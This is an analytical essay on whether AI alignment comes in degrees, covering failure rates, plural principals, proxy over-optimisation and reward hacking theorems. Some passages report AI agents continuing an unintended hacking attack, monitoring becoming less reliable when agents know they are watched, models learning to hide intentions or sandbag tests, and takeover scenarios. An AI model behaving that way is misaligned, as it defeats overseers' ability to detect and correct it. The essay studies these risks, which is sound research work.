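Sceptics doubt that an assistant can be both safe and useful enough. If it stays close to what people would have done, it may be as stuck as they are, or confidently wrong in ways they can't detect. If they push it towards plans no human would have thought of, they lose their reason for trusting it. Today's assistants could also meet the lower standard without being good evidence about their successors. *Foom & Doom 2* expects a shift to "brain-like" AI that gets its competence from reinforcement learning (training by reward),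 and argues that aligning it will be much harder than most researchers who work on language models think, though not as hard as Yudkowsky thinks. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) warns about the same kind of system, not about language models.

### When rare failures add up

Even a very reliable assistant will fail often if enough people use it. An AI that fails seriously once per million actions will do so about a thousand times in a billion actions. Großmann raises this point against the view that approximate alignment is good enough in practice, but agrees that many applications don't need perfect behaviour.

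A thousand failures in a billion actions may be quite tolerable. If the failures are independent, the total will almost always be between 900 and 1,100, and if the actions are spread over a year, there will be about three failures a day. People can plan for that. If each failure costs $10,000 to fix, the total cost is $10 million, or one cent per action, which is easily affordable for a service worth ten cents per action. It still matters who pays, since the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit.

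A system with the same average number of failures can be much worse. It might have no failures in most years but a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a flaw that causes a million failures in a day, which also averages a thousand failures a year. Its owners would see nothing wrong in a typical year, and when the failures came, there would be too many to repair.

AI failures are likely to be linked, because copies of one model share its flaws and agents respond to one another. Großmann cites a hacking incident, investigated by the evaluation organisation METR, that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents recognised that nobody had intended the attack but carried on. One noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same thing. Carlsmith expects that if a few instances of an AI go rogue, people will be able to use the vast majority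 of the others to deal with them. That is reasonable if failures are independent, but the other instances may not help much if they share the flaw.

Failures can also cause further failures. If each failure causes half of another on average, a thousand initial failures become two thousand in total. If each causes more than one, the number grows until something stops it. Großmann mentions AIs that copy themselves as one way this might happen, and adds that competition may favour systems that perform better at the expense of alignment. A failure rate measured before release may therefore be lower than the actual rate a year later.

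The tolerable error rate is far lower when nobody can repair the damage. Suppose each action has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a disaster that people can't undo. At a billion actions a day, the chance of such a disaster within a year is about 31%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a rate of about one in 36 trillion, and developers would need more than 100 trillion tests without a failure to be 95% confident they had achieved it. Testing alone can't give them that confidence, so it makes more sense to keep the system from being able to cause this kind of harm.

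So the case for tolerating errors depends on showing that errors stay small, that people notice them, and that people can correct them before the damage spreads or becomes permanent. Errors have to stay small in the plans a system actually chooses, because a system whose errors are small on average can still make a disastrous choice. Noticing errors is difficult. Großmann cites audits that found gaps in the monitoring of deployed systems, and experiments in which monitoring became less reliable when agents knew someone was watching. Training an AI against a monitor can also encourage it to hide what it is doing. Correction requires people who still have the power to change the system and a reason to do so. The owners of the video service could change its objective in an afternoon, but they may see no reason to, because viewing time increases as viewers lose sleep.

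## The case that alignment has no single scale

The owners of the video service and the viewer who sleeps badly might agree on every fact about it and still disagree about how well aligned it is. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that a system can be aligned only relative to particular people. LaCroix would ask whether the service is aligned enough, for whom, and with what sacrifices.

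Such disagreements could persist even if people agreed about morality, because morality, law, safety and usefulness to the owner are separate standards that can conflict even when everyone knows what each requires. Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, imagines that philosophers have discovered the correct moral theory, everyone has accepted it, and engineers have built it into every robot. The Jones family sends its robot to do the weekly shopping, but the theory requires robots to help those in greatest need before running errands for comfortable families. The robot leaves to build wells and deliver medical supplies instead. It acts ethically but fails to do what its owners asked.

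Baum measures alignment only against a named standard. For a moral standard X, an AI's "X-ethicality" rises with the share of its behaviour that is consistent with X. Baum defines safety separately, as resistance to harmful malfunctions, so a program that terrorists use to attack critical infrastructure counts as perfectly safe if it never malfunctions. Both definitions allow for degrees, but combining them into one overall degree of alignment requires deciding how much each standard matters.

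### Three axes

LaCroix starts from the principal-agent problem in economics. When a principal gives a task to an agent, the agent may want something different, or the principal may not know how capable the agent is or what it is doing. LaCroix applies this to AI and places misalignment on three axes. The objectives axis concerns how well a system's formal objective captures what people want from it. The information axis concerns how well people can see, understand and check what the system does. The principals axis concerns whose goals count, and LaCroix counts affected parties as principals along with the people who build, run or profit from the system.

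Predictive policing, LaCroix's main example, fails on all three. Police forces use programs to forecast where crime will happen, then send patrols there. The stated aim is to reduce crime, but nobody can train a program on future crimes, so it learns from past arrests, which depend heavily on where the police have been.

Suppose two districts each have ten crimes a week, and past records show 60 crimes in district A and 50 in district B. A predictive policing program sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and the patrol records half the crimes that happen there. After a year the records show 320 crimes in A and still 50 in B, although the districts have the same amount of crime and nobody has falsified the records. Großmann cites a 2018 study by Ensign and colleagues, who found that predictive policing can create this kind of feedback loop even when police records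 are accurate wherever officers go.

On the information axis, the force may buy a program without knowing how it works, and so be unable to tell why it picked one street over another. Outsiders can't easily check the results either. If a patrol finds no crime, the forecast may have been wrong, or the patrol may have scared off the burglars. On the principals axis, the police and the vendor choose the objective, while the residents of A live with the patrols and have the least power to correct the program.

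The city could try to fix any one of these problems.

| Change | Objectives | Information | Principals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace arrest records with a survey of crime victims | Better | Worse, if only the vendor can analyse the survey | No change |
| Publish the program and its data | No change | Better | No change |
| Give the residents of A a say in its aims | Harder to specify, because residents want different things | No change | Better |

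After the first change, the program no longer sends police to an area just because it sent them there before, but if A does have more burglaries, its residents may still face searches they never agreed to. LaCroix describes both trade-offs in the table. A more accurate objective can require data and methods that fewer people understand, and adding principals makes the objective harder to define. Ranking the three changes requires deciding how much each axis matters.

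Some comparisons need no such decision, so people can recognize some improvements without a single scale. Publishing the program improves one axis and leaves the others unchanged, unless burglars read it too. With that exception, it is an improvement for anyone who cares about information at all.

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) gives a misalignment score that depends on the topic and on which people and AI systems it covers. Two agents can therefore be aligned on one topic and misaligned on another. In its simplest form, the score is the probability that two agents drawn at random, human or AI, have incompatible goals on the topic. If *a* agents hold one goal and *b* hold the opposite goal, the score is 2*ab* / (*n*(*n* − 1)), where *n* is the total number of agents.

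| Who is included | Want more patrols in A | Want fewer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program and nine officers | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Also ten residents of A | 10 | 10 | 0.53 |
| Also 80 people from the rest of the city | 90 | 10 | 0.18 |

The program does the same things in every row, and the ten residents are no better off in the third row than in the second. Adding people whom the program doesn't harm has diluted the residents' objection in the score. The full formula also multiplies each conflict by the geometric mean of how much the two sides care about the topic. If everyone else gives the topic a weight of zero, the score falls to zero, however strongly the residents of A object. A score like this can describe how divided a population is, but it measures harm to a minority poorly.

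LaCroix is more pessimistic, and claims that for complicated goals it is impossible in principle to measure degrees of misalignment. The argument is that measuring the distance between a proxy and the true goal would require a formal statement of the true goal, and anyone who had one could use it to design a better proxy. This claim is too strong, because a measurement can be too slow or expensive to train a system on and still be good enough to show that something is wrong. The video company couldn't interview a viewer each time it chose a clip, but it could interview 500 viewers at length every year and learn that its proxy was failing. The interviews would also be a proxy, so they wouldn't give an exact distance, as LaCroix's argument implies.

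LaCroix also hypothesizes that alignment becomes harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more varied people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because it has a narrow, well-defined goal and few people have a direct stake in it. A general-purpose chatbot has to serve people in schools, hospitals and newsrooms who disagree about what it should do.

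### Competing aims under one word

Researchers who say they work on alignment may be working towards different goals. Jha and colleagues describe three. Task reliability means that a system does what its developers want it to do. Social judiciousness means that it doesn't cause or worsen undesirable trends in society. Takeover avoidance means that it doesn't pursue harmful goals of its own, especially ones that would put it beyond human control.

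Progress on one aspect of alignment can set back another. Training a chatbot to make fewer false statements makes it more reliable and reduces the misinformation it spreads. But if the training also teaches the model more about its own situation, it may become better at deceiving the people who test it, or at deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. A model that learns to keep offensive remarks out of the reasoning it writes before answering may also learn to hide what it intends to do.

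These conflicts are plausible, but Jha and colleagues don't measure how large they are. They leave future experiments to test whether reducing false statements makes a model better at scheming. They also grant that some work, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, serves several aims at once. In their view, anyone who thinks that the aims broadly support one another, or that they usually conflict, still has to show it.

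A conflict like this doesn't rule out a single ideal that unites the aims, although Jha and colleagues also argue that it does. A doctor can aim at a patient's health as a whole even when a drug helps her heart and damages her kidneys. The doctor needs some view of how much each organ matters, and people who disagree about AI often share no equivalent view. But part of their disagreement is about facts. Jha and colleagues point out that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give it low priority must think it implausible. Evidence could bring the two sides closer without anyone changing their values.

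Friederich and Dung (2026), in *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment*, object to the common suggestion that people should "solve the alignment problem" before AI can take over. They find that people who discuss it often make one or more of five assumptions:

- Alignment is binary, so a system either has it or lacks it.
- It is a natural kind, a category that exists whatever people's purposes are, as gold does and weeds do not.
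- It is mainly a technical and scientific problem.
- People can realistically achieve it.
- Researchers can clearly operationalise it, which means turning it into something they can test or measure.

Friederich and Dung conclude that each assumption may be false, not that all of them are. The assumptions can also fail separately. Baum treats safety and ethicality as matters of degree, but this doesn't imply that a high degree is unattainable. LaCroix's axes are a reason not to treat alignment as mainly technical, since better engineering won't settle a dispute over who should have a say in police patrols. The city might still be able to settle it some other way.

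Friederich and Dung add that the framing may lead society to develop and deploy AI irresponsibly fast. It can also have the opposite effect. Großmann quotes a MIRI statement that calls for stopping all AI development until someone solves the alignment problem.

### Judging by the target or by the outcome

Großmann claims that alignment is ill-defined, that it is unsolvable in general, and that solving it would still not be enough. The first claim depends partly on a choice between two ways of judging a system. People can check whether it met a target set in advance, such as the user's intentions, or they can wait and judge it by the results.

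Großmann imagines an AI that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Judged by what people wanted and knew at the time, it did well. If Transformers later caused severe harm, judging by outcomes would make the AI misaligned, so the verdict would depend on when someone made it. Judging by outcomes also makes it easy to call any harm "unintended" afterwards. People could then use misalignment to explain every failure, but not to predict one. Großmann therefore prefers a target fixed beforehand, and compares this to negligence law, where courts consider what a person could have known when they acted.

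Using a fixed target is also difficult because people have to choose it, find out what it requires in practice, and update it as their values change. The AI system may itself change those values. After a year of watching clips, the viewer may lose her taste for films, and the service would then score well against preferences it had helped to create. Großmann calls this performative target shift.

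The two ways of judging are easier to combine than Großmann's contrast suggests. Before launch, the video company could commit to a limit, such as viewers' average sleep falling by no more than ten minutes in the first year, then measure the result. Hindsight couldn't distort the standard or the date, because the company would have fixed both in advance, but the verdict would still depend on what happened to the viewers. This wouldn't catch harms that nobody had thought of. People have to look at outcomes to discover those, even if nobody deserves blame. Affected parties have good reason to care more about whether anything went wrong than about whether the system met its target.

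Großmann's second claim is that even if people agreed on a target, engineers couldn't guarantee that a complex system would meet it everywhere, partly because they can train it on only a limited number of examples and partly because verification has mathematical limits. Useful and harmful knowledge can also be hard to separate. In one of Großmann's examples, a model that isn't allowed to attack software finds a flaw in a widely used code library while writing a secure chat program. The model works around the flaw, but the unusual workaround may show attackers where the flaw is.

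One proposed answer, Guaranteed Safe AI, is to verify that a system meets a safety specification within a model of the world. Großmann replies that the guarantee depends on the specification and the model being right. The objection is fair, but the second claim is narrower than the word "unsolvable" suggests. Großmann accepts that people can solve narrow, well-specified problems, and a system can work almost all the time without a general guarantee.

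The third claim is that well-aligned systems can still do harm together. Suppose a government office receives 200 comments on a proposed rule and reads them all. Then AI assistants make commenting easy, and 50,000 people send polite, honest comments. No assistant has done anything its user would object to, but the office can no longer read all the comments. Großmann also cites experiments in which AI agents behaved less ethically in groups than alone.

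Großmann is right that alignment is insufficient here if an aligned assistant is one that serves its user. But if an aligned assistant has to serve everyone it affects, the assistants that swamped the office were not aligned. This broader definition brings back the difficulty raised by the first claim, because somebody has to say what serving everyone requires.

### Fair principles and shared disasters

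Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, accept that people have different values and propose aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process. They argue that other targets, such as human intentions or being "helpful, honest and harmless", give too little guidance to a system that deals with many parties. They also think these targets leave out the need to justify a system's actions to the people affected. By their standard, the policing program could do exactly what the police intended and still be misaligned if nobody could justify it to the residents of A.

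Großmann replies that this moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. That is true, but the new problem may be easier, since people who disagree about abortion or taxes often accept the same elections and courts. LaCroix raises a stronger objection, which is that a fair process deals mainly with the principals axis. Even if the residents and the police agreed on the program's purpose, the program could still learn from misleading arrest records, and they could still be unable to check it. LaCroix also doubts that any real process is completely fair, because people with more power, expertise or information influence it more.

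Current training methods fall short of such a process. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and training on a written constitution all fail to give a model's answers to morally controversial questions enough justification or political legitimacy. Gabriel and Keeling have a promising way to choose a standard and decide whose claims count, but people would still have to build the process and then find out how far a system is from the standard it produces.

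Those who believe in a threshold reply that nobody needs a complete scale to recognise a disaster. In *Aligned to whom?*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call the question moot for now because, they say, developers can't yet give an AI any particular goal. They add that most people agree the destruction of all life would be bad, however much they disagree about religion or policy. If developers could one day choose an AI's goal, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest aiming for "coherent extrapolated volition", which is what all living people would converge on if they knew more and were more the kind of people they wish they were.

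This reply works for the worst outcomes. Almost any standard that people seriously propose ranks extinction below a world where video services leave viewers tired. The reply works less well for the next level of severity, because people disagree about whether a comfortable future in which humans have permanently handed power to AIs would be a disaster at all. It helps little with video services or police patrols. Großmann adds that people may not be able to identify catastrophic risks in advance, since small changes can interact and build on one another. That is a problem for limiting alignment to catastrophes, but people can still agree to avoid the ones they can foresee.

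The question of whom to align with remains even after survival is secure. Tetraspace, who coined "notkilleveryoneism" as a name for the aim of keeping AI from killing everyone, raises it in *Alignment to Evil*. Tetraspace argues that an organisation that had solved the rest of alignment could choose a superintelligence's goals. If it wasn't committed to the common good, it would choose whatever its own members liked, and everyone else would lose out. People can safely postpone the question only if they will still be able to answer it before anyone has that power.

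People who agree on the worst outcome can also disagree about how much to give up to avoid it. Someone dying of a disease that AI might help cure and a healthy person of the same age can both rank extinction last but disagree about whether to accept a 1% risk of it.

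## How losses grow as a flawed objective is pursued harder

When Grace questioned the fragility argument in a 2019 blog post, people talked past one another partly because they meant different things by "fragile". Reviewers of the post proposed defining fragility as sensitivity, meaning how much worse the outcome gets when an objective changes slightly and everything else stays the same. This depends on how the system pursues its objective, since an error that ruins the future under an extreme optimiser may hardly matter under a mild one. It also depends on what counts as a slight change, because two objectives that look nearly identical to a person may be far apart in an AI's representation of the world.

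As the earlier example showed, an objective that scores 999 of 1,000 plans correctly can still lead a system to choose the one plan it badly overrates. Whether the system chooses that plan depends on how hard it searches.

Suppose the values of the 999 plans are spread evenly from 0 to 90 points, and the objective scores them all correctly. The remaining plan is worth 0 points, but the objective gives it 100. The system draws some plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score.

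| Plans drawn | Chance of drawing the bad plan | Average value of the plan it carries out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 45 |
| 10 | 1% | 81 |
| 30 | 3% | 85 |
| 100 | 10% | 81 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 33 |
| 5,000 | 99% | Less than 1 |

The objective is the same in every row. Searching harder helps at first because the system finds better ordinary plans, but the outcome gets worse once it finds the bad one. Past about 30 plans the system is over-optimising, meaning further gains on the proxy reduce what people care about.

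*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) defines an objective as catastrophic if human value falls to its lowest possible level as optimising power grows without limit, whatever method of optimisation the system uses. In a world with finitely many states, none of which people consider perfect, one wrong score is enough to make an objective catastrophic. In the paper's example, a railway junction has two switches and so four possible settings. The AI agrees with people about three of the settings but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which the trains crash.

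In a continuous world, researchers might test an objective by checking that it seldom differs from human values by more than some tolerance. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic objective can pass this test however strict it is. They construct such an objective by adding a spike to human values at the worst possible state. The spike is so narrow that the test almost never lands on it, but a strong enough optimiser ends up there.

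The theorem proves that such objectives exist but does not show how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues describe their construction as unnatural and expect the most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned. So Yudkowsky is right that passing such a test guarantees nothing about an extreme optimiser, but Grace could still be right about what training usually produces.

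### Leaving something out

An objective can also go wrong by omitting something, as in Yudkowsky's example of a mind that lacks boredom. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. In the model, a state of the world is a list of attributes that people care about. Utility, which measures how good the state is for people, rises with each attribute. Resources are limited, so beyond some point increasing one attribute means reducing another. A robot, representing any AI system, gets a reward that depends on only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world until that reward is as high as possible.

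The paper's example is a recommendation service with four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four. No attribute can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure, and the service starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

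| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises with each row of the table, so someone who watched only the proxy would see steady progress. Utility peaks in the second row and finishes below where it started. The losses also accelerate. Raising the proxy from 10 to 12 lowers utility by half a point, and raising it from 12 to 14 lowers utility by another three and a half. At the peak, an extra point of revenue reduces diversity by one point, but by the fourth row it reduces diversity by about seven.

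In their first theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles into a final state, every unrewarded attribute is at its minimum in that state. If an unrewarded attribute such as diversity were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to earn more revenue.

The final utility in this world depends on how many attributes the designers reward:

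| Attributes rewarded | Final value of each rewarded attribute | Final utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.07 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 5.77 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 |

Leaving out one of the four attributes loses 13% of the best possible utility, and leaving out three loses half. These losses are graded, unlike the total loss in Yudkowsky's worthless future, because utility here is the sum of the attributes. If it were their product, all three incomplete objectives would end with zero utility.

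Giving an attribute the wrong weight does much less damage than omitting it. If the designers reward all four attributes but weight revenue and engagement 10% too high and the other two 10% too low, final utility is 19.9 instead of 20. If they give revenue and engagement twice the weight of the other two, it is 19.0. Small departures from the best state barely reduce utility, so a small error in the weights causes a very small loss.

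Large errors in the weights can be almost as harmful as leaving attributes out. At ten to one, final utility is 15.5, compared with 14.1 when two attributes are left out. Cross and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their example, an AI runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some objective that values both still gives its highest ranking to serving as many meals as possible and satisfying nobody. An objective can therefore include everything people care about and still lead to a bad outcome if its weights are wrong enough.

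### Losses without a limit

Utility in the recommendation service can't go below 10, because no attribute can go below zero and the robot always gains something in return for what it takes from an attribute. Losses can grow without limit only if the robot can keep reducing attributes indefinitely.

In a simple example, a world has two attributes, *s*₁ and *s*₂, and its utility is *s*₁ + *s*₂. The attributes must satisfy exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) ≤ 2, where exp(*s*) is *e* ≈ 2.718 raised to the power *s*. The designers reward only *s*₁.

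| *s*₁ (rewarded) | *s*₂ (unrewarded) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.49 | −1 | −0.51 |
| 0.67 | −3 | −2.33 |
| 0.693 | −10 | −9.31 |

The robot first uses up spare resources, and utility rises to its maximum of 0. After that it can raise *s*₁ only by lowering *s*₂, and each further cut frees less. Between the last two rows it gains about 0.025 points of reward and costs people 7 points of utility. *s*₁ can never quite reach 0.6932, so the robot keeps lowering *s*₂ in pursuit of ever smaller gains. (The sum of squares would not work here. The square of −5 is as large as the square of 5, so a very negative attribute would use up resources instead of freeing them.)

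The result depends on how far *s*₂ can fall. If it can't fall below −1, the robot stops at a utility of −0.51, which is better than where it began. The robot leaves people worse off than at the start only if *s*₂ can fall below about −1.6.

In their second theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify when this kind of decline is certain. For every incomplete objective in their model and any level of utility, however low, the robot eventually pushes utility down to that level or lower, provided the floor under an unrewarded attribute is low enough. This is true if and only if a condition called compactness holds. Compactness means, roughly, that going far enough in any direction leads to states that either violate the resource constraint or give people less than a given level of utility.

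This usually happens because of diminishing returns. As the robot increases the rewarded attributes, each further unit adds less utility or uses more resources, so the trade eventually becomes bad for people. *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example where it never does. The constraint is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the robot is rewarded only for *y*. Each unit of *x* it gives up makes room for one unit of *y*, which is worth twice as much to people. This rate never changes, so people keep gaining for as long as the trade continues.

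In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth raises two objections to the second theorem as an account of why proxies fail. First, the theorem describes what would happen if the floors were low, but in many cases they aren't, and they may be high enough to prevent the loss. Second, compactness rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value. Someone who thinks nothing could be worse than extinction has such a utility function, and proxies can obviously fail by that person's standards too.

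Neth proposes a replacement condition called Actual Balance. It holds when some unrewarded attribute is above its minimum today and every possible world in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today's world. Sleep is a plausible example, since nothing the video service could offer would make up for having none. If the condition holds, the first theorem implies that a robot that settles at the maximum of its proxy leaves people worse off than they are now. The condition requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, not numerical values. It doesn't determine how much worse the outcome will be or how soon it will happen.

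Actual Balance seems to measure the right thing for an argument about harm, because it compares the outcome with the present instead of with an ideal. In the recommendation service, rewarding two attributes made people worse off only because they started at 16. If they had started at 8, the same flawed objective would have made them much better off.

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes the stronger claim that, under strong optimisation, the developer's utility plausibly falls by default as the proxy rises, and can fall without bound. The paper's reason is that milder results require the gap between proxy and utility to meet narrow conditions. But unlimited loss also requires narrow conditions, because utility must have no lowest value and the system must always be able to reduce it further.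 A fall to some very bad level is more plausible, and would be serious enough for most purposes.

### Proxies that nobody can game

A designer could safely optimize a proxy simpler than the true objective if raising the expected proxy reward could never lower the expected true reward. Skalse et al. (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a proxy unhackable and show that this standard is very demanding. If a system can choose among all policies, including randomized ones, an unhackable proxy must rank every policy just as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is constant.

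A proxy can rank plans in the right order and still be hackable if the system can choose between them at random. For example, three plans might have true values of 3, 2 and 0, and proxy scores of 3, 1 and 0. A coin toss between the best plan and the worst averages 1.5 on both measures. A system that switches from the middle plan to the coin toss therefore raises its average proxy score from 1 to 1.5 but lowers its average true reward from 2 to 1.5.

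A strong optimiser would do no harm in this example, because it would choose the plan that both rewards rank first. A proxy is hackable if some change in the system's behaviour would raise the proxy and hurt people, but the system may never make that change, and the damage may be small if it does. Skalse and colleagues also find that useful unhackable proxies always exist if the system can choose only from a finite set of policies, so limiting what a system can do may be easier than perfecting its reward.

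Correlation is a weaker standard than unhackability and gives weaker protection. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) points out that when optimisation breaks the correlation, as Carlsmith describes, people can end up with less true reward than ordinary behaviour gave them.

### Measurements on language models

The theorems describe what happens in the long run, so they don't show how quickly optimizing a real proxy starts to make outcomes worse. Experiments with reward models give some idea. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for what people think of the answers.

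Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can optimise for such a proxy. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which they called the gold model. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimised answers for the smaller models' scores and used the gold model to score the same answers.

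They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes to earn higher scores. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is zero when the optimised system gives each answer as often as the original did, and grows as the two move apart. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score was close to:

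- *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* sampling
- *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning

α describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the improvement. The best-of-*n* gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, if the formula holds that far. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-*n* sampling gains 0.8 at a distance of 1, 1.25 at a distance of 2.5, and 0.8 again at a distance of 4.

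Best-of-*n* sampling moves away from the original system slowly as *n* grows. Choosing from 60,000 answers instead of 1,000 raises *d* only from about 2.4 to about 3.2. Gao and colleagues found their formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original system, because each step starts from the system that the last step produced.

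Larger reward models and more data both reduced over-optimisation, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger, more capable language model didn't exploit the proxy's flaws any faster. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at nearly the same distance for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is mildly encouraging, but the experiment compared only two sizes, both small by today's standards.

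*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods well, with the language model GPT-4 judging the answers.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. This law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

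Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the largest possible gain only slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises that gain by about 41%. Optimising beyond what the data supports adds nothing and risks a decline, though in Aouad and colleagues' mathematical model, the gain from a carefully built proxy levels off at that point instead of falling.

These curves support the view that moderate errors cause moderate losses, at least for language models that answer questions. The decline is smooth, developers can detect it if they have a better measure than the proxy, and stopping early avoids it. But the worst possible result in these experiments was a bad answer. None of the systems could take resources from anyone or stop the researchers from switching to another proxy. The gold model is also a proxy for human judgement, so the experiments can't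 reveal flaws that it shares with the smaller models.

### Rare but enormous errors

The smooth curves may depend on what kind of errors the proxy makes. Suppose an answer's score is its true value plus random noise, and both follow a bell curve. Gao and colleagues show that higher-scoring answers are then better on average, though their true value rises by less than their score. If value and noise vary equally, an answer that scores 4 points above average is worth about 2 points more than average. Under these assumptions, optimising harder never makes answers worse on average. The gold scores did fall in their experiments, so noise like this can't have been the only problem.

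The result is different if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are more common than under a bell curve. In the following example, true value follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the chance of an error larger than *t* is 1 in 1,000*t*³.

| Size | Answers whose true value is larger | Answers whose error is larger |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 1 in 27,000 |
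| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 125,000 |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 216,000 |

A score a little over 3 usually reflects the answer's real quality, but a score over 6 is almost always the result of an error, and the answer is typically no better than average. Someone who tested the proxy on a few thousand answers would find that high scores meant good answers, and would have no warning that this stops being true at much higher scores.

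Developers often try to limit over-optimisation by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with the policy's KL divergence from the original system. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this works when errors in the reward are light-tailed, meaning that very large ones are extremely rare. The best policies then reach arbitrarily high utility as developers relax the penalty. When the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward and be no more useful than the original system.

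The KL penalty fails because a policy can gain a lot of reward without changing much. Suppose one answer in a billion is mistakenly given a score of a million. A policy that gives this answer once in a thousand responses raises its average score by about 1,000, but its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.013, compared with about 6 for best-of-1,000 sampling. The penalty is therefore small, and the system behaves as it always did in the other 999 responses.

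"Catastrophic" therefore means something milder here than it does to Yudkowsky. The training loses all its benefit, but people end up roughly where they were before it. A disaster would also require the wrongly scored answers to be harmful.

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of real reward models and found results consistent with light-tailed errors, which helps to explain why over-optimisation has been manageable in practice. They warn that future rewards may be different, because heavy tails are common in the real world. For instance, a system rewarded for sales might find one fraud that increases sales more than a thousand honest improvements would together.

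### How much a designer would have to say

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a very capable system would have too many possible failures for a designer to rule out in advance, even if correcting the objective might well fix each one. They study fixed objectives that score only outcomes, as when a designer rewards an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

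Their definition of catastrophe starts from two robots. One has untrained, random controls, so it falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and pursues a random objective, and it is competent enough to rearrange the world into something that people probably can't live with. A catastrophe is any result worse than a threshold set between these two outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues then calculate how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to stay above the threshold. The minimum is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer has to list. The list must be long because most of the outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, and the system will need one it can reach.

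Suppose one attainable outcome in a hundred is safe, the designer wants a safe result at least half the time, and any particular outcome is attainable in one environment out of a billion. In the paper's simplest case, the objective must then contain at least 2.3 billion bits of information. A phone could easily store that much, but people would have to compare pairs of answers at least 2.3 billion times to supply it, because each comparison gives at most one bit. Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset has 300,000 comparisons. If each outcome were attainable in only one environment out of 10²⁰, the requirement would be a hundred billion times greater, and no method could meet it.

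The calculation assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Grace's comparison with face-learning programs counts against this assumption. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of similar outcomes that share a value, and argue that the list would still be very long because a group may be as hard to attain as any one of its members. But they still treat the groups as unrelated, so their result doesn't show how much real generalisation would shorten the list.

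The same paper has a more hopeful theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a tiny amount of information about people's preferences is enough for some objective to do better than untrained behaviour, provided the system doesn't pursue that objective too hard. The theorem shows that a suitable amount of pressure exists, but not how to find it.

### Graded loss or collapse

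Whether a small error causes a small loss depends on several conditions, and a system may meet some of them without meeting the others.

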